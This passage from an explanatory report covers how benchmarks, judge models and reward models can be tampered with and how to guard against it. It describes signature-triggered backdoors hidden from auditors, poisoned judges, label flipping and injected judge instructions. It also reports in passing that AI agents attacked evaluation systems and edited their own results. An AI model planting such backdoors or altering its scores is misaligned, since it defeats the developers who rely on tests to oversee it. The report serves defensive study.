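Their first construction uses a digital signature, a piece of data that only the holder of a secret key can create but anyone with the matching public key can check. The attacker adds a signature check to the model. If part of an input is a valid signature for the rest, the model gives the output the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves normally. An auditor who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to find any difference between this model and a clean one, which no efficient method can do if the signature scheme is secure.

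Someone who can examine the network might notice the signature check. The second construction hides a backdoor even from an auditor who has the complete network and its training data. It applies to certain simple networks built from random features, and its proof assumes that a particular mathematical problem is too hard to solve efficiently. The proof does not cover the large networks that developers use as reward models, so it is unknown whether an attacker could hide a backdoor in one of them equally well.

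The attacker also needs control over training or the finished weights. An annotator who flips a few labels could not plant such a backdoor, but a dishonest operator of a training platform or the publisher of a reward model might.

A signature backdoor would be much less useful in a reward model than in a model that answers users directly. During reinforcement learning, the policy would earn the hidden reward only if a prompt and response contained a valid signature, which neither the policy nor the auditor can forge. The attacker would therefore also have to place signed material in the training prompts or elsewhere in the training process. To affect ordinary training, a corrupt reward has to change the scores of responses the policy writes, and the developer can save those responses and score them again with an independent reward model.

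## Protecting tests and training signals before they are used

A developer can make tampering harder by controlling who may change a benchmark or reward model and by keeping evidence of every change. Most of these safeguards come from ordinary computer security, and each one stops only certain kinds of tampering.

### Documented cases

There seems to be no confirmed public case of anyone deliberately corrupting a benchmark or reward model to harm an AI developer. The best-known case of tampering with AI training happened at ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. Fortune (2024) reported that the company had confirmed firing an intern who had "maliciously interfered" with model training.

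ByteDance then sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company claims that he altered code in an internal project in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources. It says he disrupted a research project but no official ones. These are one side's allegations, and they concern training code and do not mention a benchmark or reward model.

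Some office workers admit to altering performance metrics to make AI tools look worse, which resembles corrupting a test. ITPro's *How to prevent employees from sabotaging AI rollouts* describes a survey of 1,200 employees by the AI company Writer and a research firm, in which 29 percent said they had sabotaged their employer's use of AI. Altering metrics was an extreme case, and the 29 percent also includes people who simply refused to use the tools. Nobody has confirmed the individual cases.

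The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that tampering is rare, because victims may mistake tampering for an accident or choose not to report it. AI agents have already attacked evaluation systems, as in the Hugging Face incident, so developers have reason to protect their tests even if no person tries to corrupt them.

### Hashes, signatures and version records

| Safeguard | Tampering it would reveal or prevent | What it would miss |
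|---|---|---|
| Hash | Any change to a file after someone recorded its hash | A file that was already corrupt |
| Signature | A file from anyone without the publisher's key | A dishonest publisher or a stolen key |
| Version record | An edit with no named author or reason | A bad edit with a plausible reason |
| Separate duties | One person rigging a test and then approving a release | People who collude or review carelessly |
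| Isolated scoring | A model or its trainers changing the scorer | A scorer that was corrupt from the start |
| Several label suppliers | A bias from one supplier | A bias that the suppliers share |

A cryptographic hash is a short string calculated from a file. Changing even one character gives a completely different string, and nobody has a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Suppose the bank in the earlier example records hashes of its questions, reference answers and scoring code. If someone later rewrites one answer to recommend the high-fee fund, the hash of the answers will no longer match the recorded one.

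The bank also needs a hash of the instructions it gives its judge model, because a single added sentence could make the judge ignore the choice of fund. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that uses a similar approach, whose published policy lists the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and its standing instructions.

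A hash protects a download only if the hash comes from somewhere the attacker can't reach. Someone who breaks into a website and replaces a dataset can also replace the hash beside it. A digital signature solves this, because the attacker would need the publisher's secret key to sign the new file.

A signature shows who published a file and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't show that the publisher is honest. The attackers in the BenchDoor and BadJudge studies could have put valid signatures on their poisoned datasets and backdoored judges. Once someone discovered the tampering, though, a developer could have used the signatures to find every other file signed with the same key.

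Version records also help, especially after a large revision like FrontierMath's. If they include the author and reason for each edit, a reviewer who finds a suspicious change can check all of that author's other edits.

### Dividing the work

Someone who can edit the scorer, train the model and approve its release can rig the process alone. A developer can give these jobs to different people and require someone other than the author to approve each change to a test. Ideally, the reviewer should gain nothing from a higher score.

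Large AI companies haven't always restricted access this carefully. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, in The Indian Express, cites five people familiar with OpenAI's practices who said that anyone there with access to its code could see the technical details of many projects. An insider who can read a scorer can do less damage than one who can edit it, but can still learn which mistakes it would miss. One source said that OpenAI reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026. A former OpenAI researcher blamed competition for weak security, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

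In isolated scoring, the model sends its answers to a separate machine, which holds the scorer and returns only a score. This would have stopped the agents in Atinafu and Cohen's experiment from editing their own results. The separate machine must also treat the answers as untrusted, because a scorer that runs code from an answer could give the model access to that machine.

Using several label suppliers limits the damage any one of them can do to a reward model, but the benefit depends on how the developer divides the work. For example, honest annotators choose the safe response 95 percent of the time in the 200 preference pairs about private messages, but one of three suppliers could be corrupt and always choose the unsafe response.

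If each supplier labels a third of the pairs, the safe response wins about 63 percent of them, and the fitted gap falls from 2.94 to 0.55. If all three label every pair and the majority decides, the safe response wins whenever both honest suppliers choose it. If their mistakes are independent, this happens in about 90 percent of pairs, and the gap is 2.23. The corrupt supplier would also stand out, because it would disagree with each honest supplier on 95 percent of the pairs, while the honest suppliers would disagree with each other on only 9.5 percent.

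This takes three times as many labels, so a developer might use it only for sensitive subjects.

### What hidden tests prevent

Keeping test questions secret prevents developers from training on them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes. After its June 2026 update, FrontierMath had 338 problems, of which Epoch AI had made 12 public. Mathematicians outside Epoch could check those 12 but had to rely on Epoch to check the rest.

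A publisher can reduce this problem by publishing a hash of the hidden test before anyone takes it, then releasing the questions after retiring the test. Outsiders can then confirm that the publisher didn't change the questions after seeing the scores, and can check the answers for errors. By then, though, developers may have relied on a faulty test for a year or more.

Secrecy also doesn't stop a developer from specialising in the kinds of task it expects to be tested on. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator knows about only some of the tasks that matter to society but wants a model that is good at all of them. The developer wants a high score and may know about tasks that the evaluator doesn't.

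If the evaluator announces a fixed set of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on any others. If the evaluator instead draws one task at random from a hidden set, the developer does best by preparing for every task that might be in it. The developer may even prepare for tasks the evaluator has never heard of. Truong and colleagues prove a limit on how far the resulting model can fall short of the best possible one:

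Loss ≤ 4B × TV(μ, π)

Here μ gives each task's importance to society, and π gives the developer's beliefs about how likely each task is to be tested. TV, the total variation distance, is the share of the weight that would have to move to turn μ into π. B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on a task. The loss can never exceed B, so the guarantee is useful only if TV is less than a quarter.

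Testing only one task gives a very noisy score. Using more tasks makes the score more reliable but tells the developer more about what the evaluator tests. If the evaluator draws k tasks in each of t rounds from a total of N, and the developer starts with the right beliefs, the limit becomes

Loss ≤ 4B × kt / (kt + N)

With 400 tasks in total and eight in each round, this limit exceeds B after 17 rounds and no longer guarantees anything, though the developer won't necessarily have specialised by then.

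Truong and colleagues also simulated the game using 48 AI systems' results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The simulated evaluator knew about only four of eight underlying skills. When it didn't correct its choice of tasks, the loss from leakage grew over 200 rounds, and grew faster with more tasks. When it kept finding and filling gaps, the loss rose at first and then fell. These losses were only a few thousandths, though, while the overall performance measure ranged from roughly 0.25 to 0.55. The study didn't observe real developers, who might have other reasons to build a broadly capable model.

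An evaluator that hides its questions should also limit how often a developer can try them, because a developer can get a flattering score by trying many times and reporting the highest. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. One leading developer had tested 27 private versions of a model there and published the result of the best one.

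### Who holds the answers

A hidden test protects against training on its items only if the model's developer doesn't have a copy. When OpenAI announced a record FrontierMath score for its o3 model in December 2024, few people knew that the company had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI had the solutions to all but 50, a holdout set that Epoch was still completing.

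Epoch couldn't disclose OpenAI's involvement without the company's permission, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know about the arrangement. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that most of them believed only Epoch would use their work. In the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems.

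None of this shows that OpenAI broke the agreement. But outsiders couldn't check whether it had, and they didn't learn that they needed to until after the score had made news. Epoch now states on the benchmark's page that OpenAI funded it and has exclusive access to part of it.

Epoch can use the holdout set to check whether a model was trained on the other problems, but this check is not very sensitive. If a model solves about half the problems, the standard error of the difference between its scores on 50 holdout problems and the other 250 is about eight percentage points. Its score on the other problems would have to be about 15 points higher than its holdout score before chance became an unlikely explanation. OpenAI also receives the holdout questions without their solutions, so it could in principle work out the answers itself.

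A test is safer with an organisation that doesn't build or sell models. In August 2026, the US standards institute NIST launched a program that tests models in a closed environment on data their developers haven't seen. According to *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026), the program will begin with models that analyse images.

### Proving a score with trusted hardware

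An evaluator may refuse to give its questions to a developer, while the developer refuses to hand over its model. A secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory, lets them run the test without either one seeing the other's files. The chip hashes each layer of software as it loads and signs the results with a key that only the chip holds. Both sides check this signed record, called an attestation, against the software they agreed to run, then send in the encrypted model and questions.

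In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used this method to produce a public record that links the hashes of the model, test data and scoring code to the final score. In their design, a second enclave can later show users that they are talking to the model that received that score. Without this step, a developer could test one model and release another.

The experiment ran three benchmarks, with 500 prompts each, on a version of Llama-3.1-8B compressed to fit in an Amazon enclave. The table shows the cost with and without the enclave.

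| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| No enclave, four processor cores | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| No enclave, graphics processor | $0.12 | 202 |

The enclave cost about 2.2 times as much as the same number of ordinary processor cores and 48 times as much as a graphics processor. The paper's summary says 21.7 times as much as a graphics processor, but that figure is for ordinary cores without the enclave. An attested score applies only to the exact version tested. The compressed model scored 51.4 percent on MMLU in the enclave, compared with 58.9 percent for the uncompressed model on the graphics processor.

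Newer graphics processors also have enclaves. Trask and colleagues used one to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unused questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. They put the computing overhead at less than 5 percent, but that figure comes from a 2023 post by the chipmaker Nvidia, not from their own test. They found legal agreements and code review to be a bigger obstacle than computing overhead.

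The test still required some trust in Google, because the evaluators could not inspect all of Google's code or independently rebuild every part of the system, and Google's own service signed and verified the attestation. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave would shut down if a model changed its own test software, because the hash would no longer match. But the chip calculates the hashes as the software loads, so detecting a later change would require another check.

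### Proving a score with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they carried out a calculation correctly without revealing its private inputs. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) uses one to show that a particular reward model gave a particular score. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which works much like a hash. If the provider later switches to a cheaper or altered model, the proof becomes invalid.

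The tests used Skywork reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Creating a proof took between 50 and 206 seconds on one graphics processor, and checking it took 2 to 5 seconds. These timings come from one to five runs in each of four settings. At the slowest speed, proving a million scores for a reinforcement learning run would take about six and a half years on one processor.

A developer could check a random sample instead. If the provider had used the wrong model for 1 percent of the scores, a random sample of 300 proofs would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of those scores. The 300 proofs would take about 17 hours. The provider would have to commit to all its scores before learning which ones the developer would check.

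To make the proofs practical, Liao and colleagues converted the reward models to simpler arithmetic. The converted models chose the same response as the originals in 93.5 to 99 percent of 200 comparisons, depending on the setting. A provider would therefore need to use the converted version for all its scores, or rounding differences could look like tampering. The proof begins after the software has turned the text into numbers, so it doesn't verify that step.

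Proofs for models that generate text are at an earlier stage. In *NanoZK*, Wang (2026) took 94 seconds to produce a proof for one layer of a very small network on an ordinary processor. Wang projects that all 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, would take about 14 minutes on faster hardware. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) goes further and aims to prove that a developer trained a model as claimed. Such a proof could expose a training platform that secretly flips its users' labels. So far, its estimates of the resources needed combine measurements of separate operations on synthetic data, at the sizes of models with up to 13 billion parameters.

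Neither enclaves nor zero-knowledge proofs can show that a test is sound. If someone instructed the bank's judge model to ignore the choice of fund before the bank approved the model, an enclave would correctly attest that the assistant passed. A proof would likewise confirm every score from a reward model trained on flipped labels. Liao and colleagues state that their system doesn't prove a reward model is unbiased, and Wang excludes data poisoning from the attacks that NanoZK addresses.

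### Rules and official guidance

The clearest legal duty to protect against poisoning is in Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data or on pre-trained components used in training. A reward model downloaded from another company would seem to count as such a component. Its list of attacks doesn't mention data used only for testing, so it less clearly covers a corrupt benchmark that is never used in training.

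These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

In the United States, NIST's guidance on these subjects is voluntary. Its report *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks on AI systems, including data poisoning, and defences against them. NIST intends this classification to give later standards and practice guides a common vocabulary.

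More recently, in January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on AI 800-2, a draft guide to choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. A companion report, AI 800-3, recommends statistical methods for measuring the uncertainty in a score, which NIST demonstrates on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks. These methods can help a developer decide whether a small gain is due to chance, but they can't show whether the scorer is corrupt.
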